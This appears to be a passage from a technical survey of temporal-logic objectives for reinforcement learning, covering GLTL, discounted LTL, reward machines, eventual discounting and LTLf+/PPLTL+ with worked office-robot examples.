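In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) object that GLTL has "unclear semantics for nesting operators" and prefer a logic that discounts truth values. The 2017 paper describes F_θ p as achieving p within a random number of steps. If p is replaced by a formula that itself takes time, it is unclear whether the inner task has to start within that window or finish within it.

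Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a precise definition. Each operator gets its own extra proposition e, which is true at each step with probability θ, independently of everything else. Then they rewrite the formula as an ordinary LTL formula:

- F_θ φ becomes ¬e U φ.
- G_θ φ becomes φ U (φ ∧ e).
- φ U_θ ψ becomes (φ ∧ ¬e) U ψ.

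(The paper's explanation of the first rule prints a different formula, under which φ would have to stay false until the expiry. The displayed equation is the correct one.)

For instance, F_θ(mail ∧ F_θ desk) becomes ¬e₁ U (mail ∧ (¬e₂ U desk)). The value of a GLTL formula on a trace is the probability that its rewritten version is true.

Under the 2023 definition, the inner task only has to start within the outer window. Under the 2017 construction, it has to finish within that window, because the outer operator can still expire while the inner machine is running. Suppose θ = 0.1 and the robot is in the mail room only at step 5 and at the front desk only at step 10. Under the 2023 definition, the first operator must survive five steps and the second another five, so the value is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Under the 2017 construction, the first operator must survive all ten steps and the second must survive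 the last five, so the value is 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21. If a robot never leaves its dock, the value of F_θ G_θ dock is 1 under the 2023 definition, as one would hope, but 1/(2 − θ) ≈ 0.53 under the 2017 construction.

Even with a precise definition, a nested formula can behave differently from its LTL counterpart. A robot that is at its dock at every second step satisfies GF dock, but the value of G_θ F_θ dock on this trace is 0.67 for θ = 0.1. Reducing θ to 0.01 for both operators leaves the value at 0.67. In every two steps, the outer operator has two chances to expire, which makes the formula true, and the inner operator has one chance to expire while the robot is away, which makes it false. The formula is therefore false about a third of the time. To get a value close to 1, the designer has to make the inner operator last much longer than the outer one. With θ = 0.1 for G and 0.001 for F, the value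 is 0.995. In 2021, Yang and colleagues listed GLTL among the logics that do not converge to LTL in a limit, or are not known to.

### Why GLTL is PAC-learnable

The 2021 paper left open whether GLTL is PAC-learnable, and the 2023 paper proves that it is. The proof uses a general condition on objectives called uniform continuity. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for any margin η, there is a horizon H such that any two traces with the same first H steps have values within η of each other. G ¬wet fails this condition because two traces can agree for any number of steps and still have the values 1 and 0.

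For a GLTL formula, consider the first step at which all its operators expire at once. Nothing after that step affects the truth of the formula, apart from one further step for each nested X. If the operators have expiry probabilities θ₁, …, θₖ, all of them expire together at any given step with probability θ₁ × … × θₖ. The probability that this doesn't happen within H steps is

(1 − θ₁ × … × θₖ)ᴴ

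Two traces that agree for H steps can differ in value by at most this much. This bound falls below any positive margin if H is large enough, so the formula is uniformly continuous.

The agent can then ignore everything after step H when learning a policy. This gives the task a fixed number of steps, and PAC algorithms exist for such tasks.

The theorem guarantees that a finite number of samples is enough, but that number can be impractically large. For a margin of 0.01 and θ = 0.1 for every operator, H is 44 with one operator, 459 with two and 4,603 with three. The proof also treats every possible history as a separate state, and a grid with 25 cells and four actions has up to 100⁴⁴ = 10⁸⁸ histories of length 44. The 2021 definition of learnability requires a polynomial number of samples, which would exclude this, but Yang and colleagues dropped that requirement in 2023 to separate what is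 possible from what is not. An agent that uses the 98-state product MDP needs far fewer samples because the machine's state replaces the history.

### The result depends on θ

A designer who uses GLTL has to choose θ, and the best policy can depend on that choice. In the leaking corridor example, staying carries a 0.01 probability of a wet floor at each step, and crossing to the dry room carries a one-time probability of 0.1. Under G_θ ¬wet, staying has value θ/(θ + 0.01(1 − θ)), and crossing at once has value θ + 0.9(1 − θ).

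| θ | Average window | Stay | Cross | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.917 | 0.910 | stay |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.503 | 0.901 | cross |
| LTL | no limit | 0 | 0.9 | cross |

The best policy changes at θ = 1/11. Similarly, in the earlier choice between two delivery routes, the robot takes the short route past the stairwell unless θ is below about 0.022.

Littman and colleagues present GLTL as an environment-independent way of specifying tasks. In the penalty example, the specification is independent of the probability of slipping, but not of how long a task takes. With θ = 0.1, a robot has at most a 0.35 probability of reaching a goal 10 steps away, and at most a 0.00003 probability of reaching one 100 steps away. With the farther goal, almost every training run would end without a reward. A designer could reduce θ to 0.001, but the value of G_θ good would then be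 about a hundred times as sensitive to errors in ε, and the robot would need far more tests to choose a brake.

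## What happens when truth is discounted over time?

In GLTL, a robot that first delivers coffee at step n satisfies F coffee with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, because the operator may expire first. Discounted LTL gives similar numbers without randomness by letting a formula be true to a degree between 0 and 1. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) presented it as a way to express the quality of a system, since under plain LTL a server that answers every request at once and one that keeps people waiting for hours are equally correct.

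### How a formula gets its value

Alur and colleagues adapted the logic to reinforcement learning in 2023. In their version, every temporal operator has a discount factor λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1, and different operators in a formula may have different factors. Let v(φ, w) be the value of φ on the infinite trace w:

- v(p, w) is 1 if p belongs to the first set of w, and 0 otherwise.
- v(¬φ, w) = 1 − v(φ, w).
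- φ ∨ ψ has the larger of the two values, and φ ∧ ψ the smaller.
- v(X_λ φ, w) = λ · v(φ, w[1…]).
- v(φ U_λ ψ, w) is the supremum, over all steps i, of the smallest of these numbers: λⁱ · v(ψ, w[i…]), and λʲ · v(φ, w[j…]) for every j < i.

As before, F_λ φ is short for ⊤ U_λ φ, and G_λ φ for ¬F_λ ¬φ. F_λ p has value λⁿ if p is first true at step n, and 0 if p is never true. G_λ p has value 1 − λⁿ if p is first false at step n, and 1 if p is never false. The value of F_λ p is therefore lower the later p becomes true, and the value of G_λ p is higher the later p fails. With every λ set to 1, the definition gives plain LTL.

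The table applies these rules with λ = 0.9 to the delivery trace from the first section: {dock}, {request}, { }, {wet}, {coffee}, {dock}, {dock}, …

| Formula | In LTL | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| F_λ coffee | true | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 |
| G_λ ¬wet | false | 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27 |
| F_λ coffee ∧ G_λ ¬wet | false | 0.27 |
| ¬wet U_λ coffee | false | 0 |
| G_λ(request → F_λ coffee) | true | 0.76 |

In the last row, coffee arrives three steps after the request at step 1, so F_λ coffee has the value 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 at that step, 0.27 short of full truth. The outer G multiplies this shortfall by 0.9, because it occurs at step 1, and subtracts the result from 1.

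The table also shows that the puddle lowers the value of G_λ without making it 0, and it would lower the value less if it came later. The until formula U_λ, however, is worth 0 whenever the robot gets wet before the delivery, however late it gets wet.

This discounted LTL does not add up values over time. A second cup of coffee leaves the value of F_λ coffee unchanged, whereas it would increase an ordinary discounted return. Eleni Mandrali's earlier discounted LTL (2012) did use sums.

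Discounted LTL and GLTL give the same value for a single operator applied to a proposition if λ = 1 − θ, but they differ on combinations of operators. Suppose a robot delivers its first coffee and first reaches the dock at step 10, and λ = 0.9. F coffee ∧ F dock is worth 0.35 in discounted LTL, which takes the minimum, but 0.12 in GLTL, which takes the probability that two independent operators both survive. Nested formulas get higher values in discounted LTL. For GF dock, the robot that is at its dock at every second step gets only 0.67 in GLTL, but in discounted LTL it gets 0.91 if both discount factors are 0.9 and 0.99 if both are 0.99.

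The 2014 logic is broader than the 2023 version. It has the ordinary X and U as well as the discounted until, and it allows any discounting function η that strictly decreases towards 0, such as 1/(i + 1). It can also discount the past. For example, coffee ∧ O_λ request has value λᵈ if the robot hands over a cup d steps after the latest request.

### A contradiction worth almost one half

The formula G dock ∧ F ¬dock requires the robot to stay at its dock forever and also to leave it. No trace satisfies it, so in plain LTL every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0. Now discount both operators with λ = 0.99, and suppose that the robot spends its first k steps at the dock and then leaves for good:

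| Steps at the dock, k | G_λ dock | F_λ ¬dock | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4998 |
| 150 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| forever | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to wait 69 steps (693 if λ = 0.999) and then leave. The robot has to count its steps, since nothing else distinguishes the 69th step at the dock from the 10th.

The formula G dock ∧ F ¬dock has the form φ ∧ ¬φ, since G dock is the negation of F ¬dock. Under discounting, its value can reach one half, and the value of φ ∨ ¬φ can fall to one half. A designer therefore can't rely on the equivalences of LTL to simplify a discounted formula. A contradiction in the specification is also harder to notice, because the agent's score still improves during training.

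### Two discount factors

Under F_λ₁ G_λ₂ dock, an uninterrupted stay at the dock that begins at step n and lasts m steps has value λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), and the value of the trace is that of its best stay. The outer factor λ₁ determines how much a late start lowers the value, and the inner factor λ₂ determines how long a stay must be to count as permanent.

In G_λ₁ F_λ₂ dock, each step i that is d steps before the robot's next visit to the dock incurs a penalty of λ₁ⁱ(1 − λ₂ᵈ), and the value of the trace is 1 minus the largest penalty. Lowering λ₂ increases the penalty for long gaps between visits, while lowering λ₁ reduces the penalty for late gaps. Alur and colleagues describe λ₁ as a preference for more visits in total, but strictly the value depends only on the largest penalty.

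In the table, the first number in each heading is λ₁ and the second is λ₂.

| Formula | Trace | In LTL | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.99, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG dock | at the dock from step 2 to step 11 only | false | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| FG dock | at the dock from step 20 onwards | true | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| GF dock | at the dock at steps 0, 10, 20, … | true | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
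| GF dock | at the dock from step 0 to step 19 only | false | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

With both factors at 0.9, each formula gives a higher value to the trace that violates it in LTL. Raising either factor to 0.99 reverses the order in these examples, though some margins are narrow.

### Systems without chance

Almagor and colleagues studied systems of states and permitted moves, without probabilities, and asked whether a formula's value is at least a given threshold on every run. Discounting makes this problem finite. With λ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1, for example, F_λ coffee cannot reach the threshold if coffee first arrives after step 229, so an automaton can stop tracking the formula then. For exponential discounting, the check needs only polynomial memory in the size of the formula, as for plain LTL.

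Minimum and maximum are crude ways to combine goals, but adding an operator that averages two values makes the check undecidable. A run of i steps with property a can give a formula the value η(i), and the average of η(i) and 1 − η(j) is exactly one half only if i = j. A formula can therefore compare counts of any size, which is enough to simulate an arbitrary program.

*Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (Nakagawa and Hasuo, 2014) gives an algorithm that finds a run whose value is within any chosen margin of the best, even when the formula includes averages. The margin is needed because a best run may not exist when a formula mixes discounted and ordinary operators. Suppose the robot has only one cup to deliver and the task is G_λ F coffee, with λ = 0.99 and an ordinary F. Delivering at step n makes F coffee true up to step n and false afterwards, so the run is worth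 1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺¹. That is 0.64 at step 100 and 0.99996 at step 1,000. The robot can always gain by waiting one more step, but if it waits forever it gets 0. This drop can't occur if every operator is discounted, because two traces that agree for long enough then have nearly the same value.

These results don't cover an agent whose actions have uncertain outcomes. In 2017, Littman and colleagues noted that nobody had yet developed algorithms for discounted LTL on probabilistic systems, where the objective is to maximize the formula's expected value over a policy's runs.

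### One shared factor: an ordinary reward

If all operators in a formula share one λ, there is a reward machine whose discounted return, with the same λ, equals the formula's value on every trace. Alur and colleagues build it from the inside out:

1. For a proposition p, the machine reads the first step. If p is true there, it pays 1 − λ at every step forever, which adds up to 1. Otherwise it pays nothing.
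2. For ¬φ, it pays 1 − λ minus whatever the machine for φ would pay.
3. For X_λ φ, it pays nothing for one step and then starts the machine for φ. The delay multiplies the return by λ, which is where the construction needs the shared factor.
4. For φ ∨ ψ, it runs both machines and pays whatever keeps its own total equal to the larger of the two totals.
5. For F_λ φ, it uses the fact that F_λ φ means φ ∨ X_λ φ ∨ X_λ X_λ φ and so on. It starts a new copy of the machine for φ at every step and drops the copies that can no longer win. The machine for U_λ nests a minimum inside this maximum.

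In step 4, the memory has to include one machine's lead over the other. After n steps, neither machine can earn more than λⁿ from then on, so the construction stores the lead divided by λⁿ. Once this scaled lead reaches 1, the construction drops the machine that is behind, because it can't catch up.

The formula coffee ∨ X_λ coffee, with λ = 2/3, is worth 1 if there is coffee at step 0 and 2/3 if there is coffee only at step 1. If there is coffee at step 0, the first machine earns 1/3 and the second earns nothing, so the scaled lead is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. If there is then no coffee at step 1, the lead grows to 5/4 and the comparison ends. If there is coffee at step 1, both machines earn 1/3 from then on, and the lead grows to 3/4 and then 9/8, so the comparison ends one step later.

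The proof must also show that the lead takes only finitely many values. Within any loop of its memory states, each machine adds a constant amount at each step, either 0 or 1 − λ. If two machines add the same amount, a lead of zero stays at zero, and any other lead grows by a factor of 1/λ at each step until it reaches 1. If they add different amounts, one pulls ahead until the other drops out. The comparison therefore ends after finitely many steps unless the machines are exactly tied.

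Since the machine is finite, an optimal policy in the product MDP needs only the machine's state as memory. The dock example shows that this memory must grow as λ approaches 1. The 2021 paper on transforming specifications proved that plain LTL has no such translation in general. The 2023 paper reports no experiments.

### Several factors: memory without limit

With different factors, a finite memory may not be enough. The proof uses an example that we can adapt to the robot. The robot waits for a lift, which arrives at each step with some fixed probability and takes the robot to its dock. The robot can stay there as long as it likes and then go to the front desk, where it remains. The task is

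F_λ₁ G_λ₂ dock ∧ F_λ₂ desk, with λ₁ < λ₂

If the robot waits k₀ steps for the lift and then spends k₁ steps at the dock, the run is worth the smaller of λ₁^k₀ (1 − λ₂^k₁) and λ₂^(k₀ + k₁). The first number grows with k₁ and the second shrinks, so the best k₁ is approximately where they are equal. A longer wait for the lift reduces the first number faster than the second, so the robot has to stay at the dock longer to restore the balance. For λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99:

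| Steps waiting for the lift | Best number of steps at the dock |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74 |
| 10 | 127 |
| 50 | 475 |
| 100 | 948 |

The robot has to remember exactly how long it waited, and the wait can be any length. A policy with finite memory must get some waits wrong, which lowers its expected value because every wait has a positive probability.

However, a robot that stops counting at 50 can lose very little, because a run with a wait of more than 50 steps is worth at most 0.9⁵¹ ≈ 0.005. The PAC learning proof relies on the same effect and, like the one for GLTL, ignores everything after a fixed horizon T. If λ is the largest discount factor in the formula and ε the margin, any T with λᵀ ≤ ε is long enough, because traces that agree up to step T then have values within ε of each other. For ε = 0.01, T is 44 if λ = 0.9 and 459 if λ = 0.99. The agent's state includes the label sets seen so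 far, and the agent receives the formula's value as a single reward at step T.

This works with one factor or several, but the number of histories is again impractically large. The office's 12 possible label sets give about 10⁴⁷ sequences of length 44. The 2023 paper's definition of PAC learning doesn't require the number of samples to be polynomial. The bound also depends on λ, so the "size of the formula" in that definition has to include the discount factors.

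In 2023 it was not known how to compute an exactly optimal policy for a known MDP when the discount factors differ, and the question still appears to be open. The nearest recent result is *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026), which studies policies for making a discounted sum of rewards equal a target exactly. It gives an algorithm for the best probability that a finite-memory policy can achieve, but also an example where an infinite-memory policy succeeds with probability 1 and every finite-memory policy with probability 0. The gap between finite and infinite memory, which is negligible in the lift example, can therefore be as large as possible in this related problem. Discounted LTL cannot have a gap this large, because its values change gradually and a finite-memory policy can always come within ε of the optimum.

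### Is this still the designer's task?

Discounting lets a designer encourage promptness without setting a deadline. For example, G_λ(request → F_λ coffee) has a higher value the sooner the robot serves each request. But a run that fails the task can have a higher value than one that succeeds.

Suppose a robot must deliver coffee and never get wet, and the designer writes F_λ coffee ∧ G_λ ¬wet with λ = 0.99. A dry route takes 100 steps, while a short route goes through a puddle at step 4 and reaches the customer at step 5.

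| Policy | First wet step | Coffee | In LTL | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take the short route at once | 4 | 5 | false | 0.04 |
| take the dry route | never | 100 | true | 0.37 |
| wait 64 steps, then take the short route | 68 | 69 | false | 0.495 |

The best policy is to stand still for 64 steps and then walk through the puddle. The wait only postpones the violation until discounting makes its penalty small, and it doesn't help the customer. Any dry route of 70 steps or more scores lower than this policy.

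The response formula has a similar problem. With λ = 0.99, a robot that takes 15 steps to serve a request made at step 0 and serves all later requests at least as quickly gets a value of 0.86. A robot that serves the first requests within a step or two but ignores all requests from step 200 onwards gets 0.87.

There are several ways to repair the puddle example:

- ¬wet U_λ coffee is worth 0 for both policies that go through the puddle and 0.37 for the dry route. It allows the robot to get wet after the delivery.
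- Using an ordinary G, as the 2014 logic allows, gives the same three values and also forbids puddles after the delivery. But the agent then faces the brake problem again.
- Averaging the two parts instead of taking the minimum gives 0.50, 0.68 and 0.50, so the dry route wins. With one shared λ, an average at the outermost level is also easy to learn, because the agent can simply receive half of each machine's reward.
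- Raising λ to 0.999 makes the dry route worth 0.90, while any run that gets wet before the coffee arrives is worth at most one half. The agent then needs a longer horizon and possibly more memory.

Raising λ doesn't always bring the value closer to the truth of the LTL formula. A robot that visits its dock at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies GF dock. With the same λ for both operators, the discounted formula has value 0.76 on this trace at both λ = 0.99 and λ = 0.999, because some gap between visits is always long enough and early enough to lower the value.

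The expected value is also harder to interpret than a satisfaction probability. If F_λ coffee has an expected value of 0.37, the robot may be certain to deliver the coffee at step 100, or it may deliver it at once in 37 per cent of runs and never in the others. An agent that maximizes the expected value is indifferent between the two. If a designer cares mainly about whether the coffee arrives, delay should not lower the value, and a later proposal called eventual discounting is based on this idea.

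## How can an agent be given a goal that never ends?

Suppose the office robot has to patrol. It must visit the mail room and the front desk again and again, and never step on wet floor. In LTL the task is

GF mail ∧ GF desk ∧ G ¬wet

A goal that combines two recurrence properties with a safety property isn't finitary, so no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy from a number of samples bounded in advance. There are still several ways to train or plan for such goals, with different guarantees.

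### Why a finite version falls short

On a finite trace, the patrol formula requires the robot to be in both places at the last step. A designer could ask for a single round instead, as in F(mail ∧ XF desk) ∧ G ¬wet, but the robot can stop after that round. If the designer asks for five rounds within 100 steps, a robot that completes them and then drives down the stairwell still satisfies the specification.

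The designer could also reward every round within the horizon. Suppose a safe loop takes 20 steps, so the robot completes 5 rounds in 100 steps. A shorter loop takes 10 steps, but the robot has a 0.4 probability of getting stuck at the start. The short loop gives 0.6 × 10 = 6 rounds on average, so a robot that maximizes the count chooses it despite the risk.

Recent work still uses this kind of substitute. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) want an agent to loop around several places while avoiding a dangerous one. One pass satisfies their formula, which has the form F(A ∧ XF(B ∧ XF C)) ∧ G ¬D. They get the looping by adding a reset to the automaton and using a reward that can count repetitions within a fixed number of steps.

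The infinite trace is an idealization, since no real robot runs forever. It removes the last step from the task, so that the agent can't plan around that step.

### Rewarding visits to an accepting state

The usual approach translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, builds the product MDP, and rewards the agent whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. For the patrol, four memory states are enough:

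| Memory state | Accepting? | Next state on dry floor |
|---|---|---|
| waiting for the mail room (start) | no | "round complete" if mail and desk are both true, "waiting for the desk" if only mail is, otherwise no change |
| waiting for the desk | no | "round complete" if desk is true, otherwise no change |
| round complete | yes | the same as from "waiting for the mail room" |
| has been wet | no | no change |

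A wet step leads from any state to "has been wet". The robot satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches "round complete" infinitely often.

With ordinary discounting, this reward can favour the wrong policy. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example that we can adapt to the robot. It chooses once between two routes:

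- The corridor is safe, and the robot completes a round every 2 steps.
- The ramp leads to the hatch where mail and desk are both true, so the robot completes a round at every step. But with probability 0.4 it slips into a puddle on the way up.

Suppose the first round would end at the same step on both routes, and time is counted from that step. With a reward of 1 per round, the corridor has an expected discounted return of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), and the ramp has 0.6/(1 − γ). The corridor satisfies the goal with probability 1, and the ramp with probability 0.6.

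| γ | Corridor | Ramp | Route with the higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.20 | corridor |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 6.00 | ramp |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 60.00 | ramp |

In the earlier choice between two delivery routes, raising γ made the safe route optimal. Here, raising γ favours the riskier ramp, because with γ close to 1 the return depends mostly on how often the robot completes a round. The ramp gives the higher return when its chance of success exceeds 1/(1 + γ). The 2023 paper gives the threshold as ½ for every γ, but ½ is only the limit as γ approaches 1. If a round in the corridor takes 20 steps instead of 2 and γ = 0.99, the ramp is optimal even if the robot slips 94 per cent of the time.

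### Discounting by visits instead of time

Voloshin and colleagues propose eventual discounting, which applies the factor γ only at steps where the automaton is in an accepting state. The time between visits costs nothing. A run that visits accepting states n times in total earns

1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

A run that satisfies the formula has infinitely many visits and earns 1/(1 − γ), no matter how far apart the visits are. With γ = 0.99, the corridor now has a value of 100 and the ramp 60, the same ratio as their satisfaction probabilities.

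Multiplying the expected return V by 1 − γ puts it on the same scale as a probability:

(1 − γ)V = P(π ⊨ φ) + (the expected value of 1 − γⁿ, counting only runs that fail)

The last term is the error, which is small if failing runs fail early and large if they visit accepting states many times first. Let m be the largest average number of visits to accepting states that any policy makes in its failing runs. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest eventually discounted return has a satisfaction probability within 2m·log(1/γ) of the best possible. If m = 10, this bound is 0.20 for γ = 0.99 and 0.02 for γ = 0.999.

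The guarantee is weak when failure is rare in each round but certain eventually. Suppose another patrol route passes the stairwell, and the robot falls with probability 0.001 in each round. The satisfaction probability is 0, as with a brake that can slip, but the robot completes 999 rounds on average before it falls. The route's scaled return is 0.91 for γ = 0.99, 0.50 for γ = 0.999 and 0.09 for γ = 0.9999. The ramp scores 0.6 throughout, so the stairwell route ranks above it only at γ = 0.99. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, m is finite and a large enough γ gives the right ranking, but the designer can't know how large because m depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In a continuous environment, m can be infinite because some policies may fail after an arbitrarily long time, so the brake problem remains.

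Eventual discounting also gives the agent no reason to hurry. A robot that completes a round once a day scores the same as one that does so every minute. A designer who cares about speed has to add a deadline to the formula.

### Committing to stay

No deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes FG dock, so Voloshin and colleagues use a limit-deterministic one, which is deterministic after a few guesses. Its starting state places no requirement on the robot. At any step the robot can make the automaton jump to an accepting state, which commits the robot to staying at the dock from then on. If the robot leaves the dock after that, the automaton moves permanently to a rejecting state. The jump is an extra action in the product MDP that changes only the automaton's state, so the robot learns when to take it.

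Suppose visitors knock the robot off its dock with probability 0.1 per step until the office closes after 20 steps, and nobody disturbs it later. If it commits at step 0, the formula's automaton accepts its run with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. If it waits until closing time to commit, that probability is 1. With γ = 0.9, ordinary discounting gives scaled returns of 0.53 for committing at once and 0.12 for waiting. Eventual discounting gives 0.53 and 1, because it does not discount steps spent outside the accepting state.

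Rewards that arrive only after a complete round are sparse, so Voloshin and colleagues copy each recorded step for every memory state, as *Do It for HER* later did, and add the possible jumps. They tested this replay method on two grid worlds, a continuous two-dimensional world and a simplified driving simulator. One task was to patrol between two zones while avoiding a third. Replay sped up learning in all but the driving task. But the baseline was the same method without replay, so the experiments don't compare eventual discounting with ordinary discounting. They judged each learned policy by its trajectories, since measuring a satisfaction probability is an open problem outside finite environments.

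### Average reward

The long-run average reward per step doesn't favour early rewards, but rewarding each completed round would still make the agent wrongly prefer the ramp, which would average 0.6, to the corridor, which would average 0.5. The translation in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* avoids this by rewarding every step of a successful loop, however long the loop is.

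An end component of the product MDP is a set of states, together with some of the actions available there, in which the agent can stay forever and reach any state from any other. With probability 1, a run eventually settles in an end component. The run satisfies the formula if the part of the product MDP it keeps visiting meets the automaton's acceptance condition.

Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The reward machine then works as follows:

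1. The designer selects accepting end components with exactly one action per state, such as "from the mail room go to the desk, from the desk go to the mail room".
2. The machine pays 1 for every step that the robot spends in a selected component.
3. If the robot takes any other action there, the machine pays nothing from then on.

The single action in step 1 is necessary because if the machine rewarded every step anywhere in the office, a robot that stood still would receive as much reward as one that patrolled. With this rule, the average reward is 1 for the corridor and 0.6 for the ramp. The machine needs only one more memory state than the formula's Rabin automaton.

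If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine also stores every transition seen so far and uses this set to select components. A loop may look safe until the robot first slips, and the machine then revises its selection. A robot that stopped receiving reward because it deviated can start receiving it again when it discovers a new transition. In the long run the robot sees everything that can happen in the loop it follows, so only genuine loops keep producing reward. This can take a lot of memory, since with 100 possible transitions there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets to distinguish.

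The translation preserves near-optimality as well as optimality, so a policy whose average reward is within 0.05 of the best also has a satisfaction probability within 0.05 of the best. To learn such a policy, the paper solves a sequence of discounted problems. The k-th problem has discount factor 1 − 1/k, accuracy 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². These failure probabilities add up to about 1.64 over the infinite sequence, so with probability 1 only finitely many attempts fail, and from some k on every learned policy is optimal. The agent gets no signal that this point has come. The paper reports no experiments.

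According to *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026), this was the only earlier algorithm with such a guarantee in the limit for full LTL. It needs an estimate of the transition probabilities, whereas the 2026 method stores only one value per state and action. For a product MDP with 100 states and 4 actions, that is 400 numbers instead of up to 40,000. The 2026 method handles reaching a goal, to which every LTL task reduces in principle, but it assumes an environment without end components. An office where the robot can wait at its dock violates this assumption, because waiting there forms an end component.

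### Finite formulas on the prefixes of an infinite trace

The methods so far begin with an LTL formula and an automaton for infinite traces. Aminof and colleagues instead keep the finite-trace logics and add quantifiers over the prefixes of an infinite trace. In their logic LTLf+, ∀Φ means that every prefix satisfies the LTLf formula Φ, ∃Φ that some prefix does, ∀∃Φ that infinitely many do, and ∃∀Φ that all but finitely many do. These four requirements correspond, in order, to Manna and Pnueli's safety, guarantee, recurrence and persistence classes.

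Designers can combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not", but cannot nest the quantifiers. PPLTL+ is the same logic with PPLTL formulas inside the quantifiers. Prefixes must contain at least one step.

The table applies each quantifier to the LTLf formula G(request → F coffee), which is true on a prefix when nobody is waiting for coffee at its end. The third column uses the delivery trace from the first section, with one request at step 1 and coffee at step 4. In the last column, a request comes every ten steps forever, and coffee follows each one two steps later.

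| Quantifier | What it requires | One request | Endless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀ | nobody ever waits, so coffee comes at the same step as the request | false | false |
| ∃ | at some step, nobody is waiting | true | true |
| ∀∃ | the robot clears its backlog infinitely often | true | true |
| ∃∀ | from some step on, nobody ever waits | true | false |

The ∀∃ version means the same as the LTL formula G(request → F coffee). The ∀ version is much stricter, though it looks like the natural translation of "always".

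The patrol in LTLf+ is

∀∃ F(mail ∧ last) ∧ ∀∃ F(desk ∧ last) ∧ ∀ G ¬wet

Here last marks the end of the prefix, so the first part requires infinitely many prefixes that end in the mail room. In PPLTL+ the patrol is shorter, because a past formula already describes the last step:

∀∃ mail ∧ ∀∃ desk ∧ ∀ ¬wet

Copying this version into LTLf+ would be a mistake because an LTLf formula is evaluated from the first step. ∀ ¬wet would only require a dry floor at step 0, and ∀∃ mail would only require the robot to start in the mail room.

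In PPLTL+, a designer can also write G for ∀ and F for ∃ without changing the meaning, which turns the patrol formula into the LTL formula at the start of this section. A more complex prefix formula can also replace the two recurrence conditions with one. The formula ∀∃(desk ∧ Y(¬desk S mail)) requires infinitely many visits to the desk that each follow a visit to the mail room since the previous desk visit. On infinite traces, this is equivalent to GF mail ∧ GF desk.

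### Same power, different costs

LTLf+, PPLTL+ and LTL can express exactly the same properties of infinite traces. Aminof and colleagues derive this from two facts mentioned earlier, that every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula and that LTLf and PPLTL are equally expressive. (Using LDLf or its past-time counterpart inside the quantifiers extends both logics to every property that finite-memory automata on infinite traces can check.)

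The computational complexity differs. In the table, synthesis means finding a strategy that satisfies the formula against an adversarial environment, and reasoning covers satisfiability, validity and checking a given system.

| Logic | Synthesis | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTLf+ | 2EXPTIME-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| PPLTL+ | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

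In the worst case, synthesis takes doubly exponential time for LTL and LTLf+ but singly exponential time for PPLTL+. Reasoning needs exponential memory for LTLf+ but only polynomial memory for LTL and PPLTL+.

Checking whether a specification is contradictory can take more memory in LTLf+ than in PPLTL+ because the DFAs for its prefix formulas can be larger. A search for a satisfying trace can store one automaton state at a time. In LTLf+ there may be doubly exponentially many states, so storing one takes exponentially many bits, while a PPLTL+ state takes one bit per temporal operator. The check is therefore harder in LTLf+ than in LTL, although LTLf+ is meant to make synthesis easier.

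PPLTL+ doesn't give an efficient way to solve LTL synthesis, because for some LTL formulas, every equivalent PPLTL+ formula is exponentially longer. The reverse is also true, so neither logic is always more concise.

LTLf+ has a practical advantage over LTL because its algorithm never has to make a Büchi automaton deterministic. The algorithm translates each prefix formula into a DFA, minimizes it, and runs the DFAs side by side. It then solves a game whose winning condition combines requirements on which DFAs accept infinitely often. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (Hausmann, Zhu et al., 2025) presented the first working solvers. One converts the ∀ and ∃ parts into recurrence conditions before solving the game, and the other handles them directly. The direct method was often, but not always, faster.

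### One automaton per component

In an MDP the environment moves by chance and has no interest in defeating the agent, which allows a simpler construction. De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, build one Büchi automaton for each quantified formula:

- For ∃Φ, they take the DFA for Φ and make its accepting states permanent. One good prefix is then enough.
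- For ∀Φ, they take the DFA for ¬Φ, make its accepting states permanent, and accept the runs that never reach one.
- For ∀∃Φ, they use the DFA for Φ unchanged and read it as a Büchi automaton.
- For ∃∀Φ, they make two copies of the DFA for Φ. The run starts in the first copy and can jump once to the second, where it must stay in accepting states forever.

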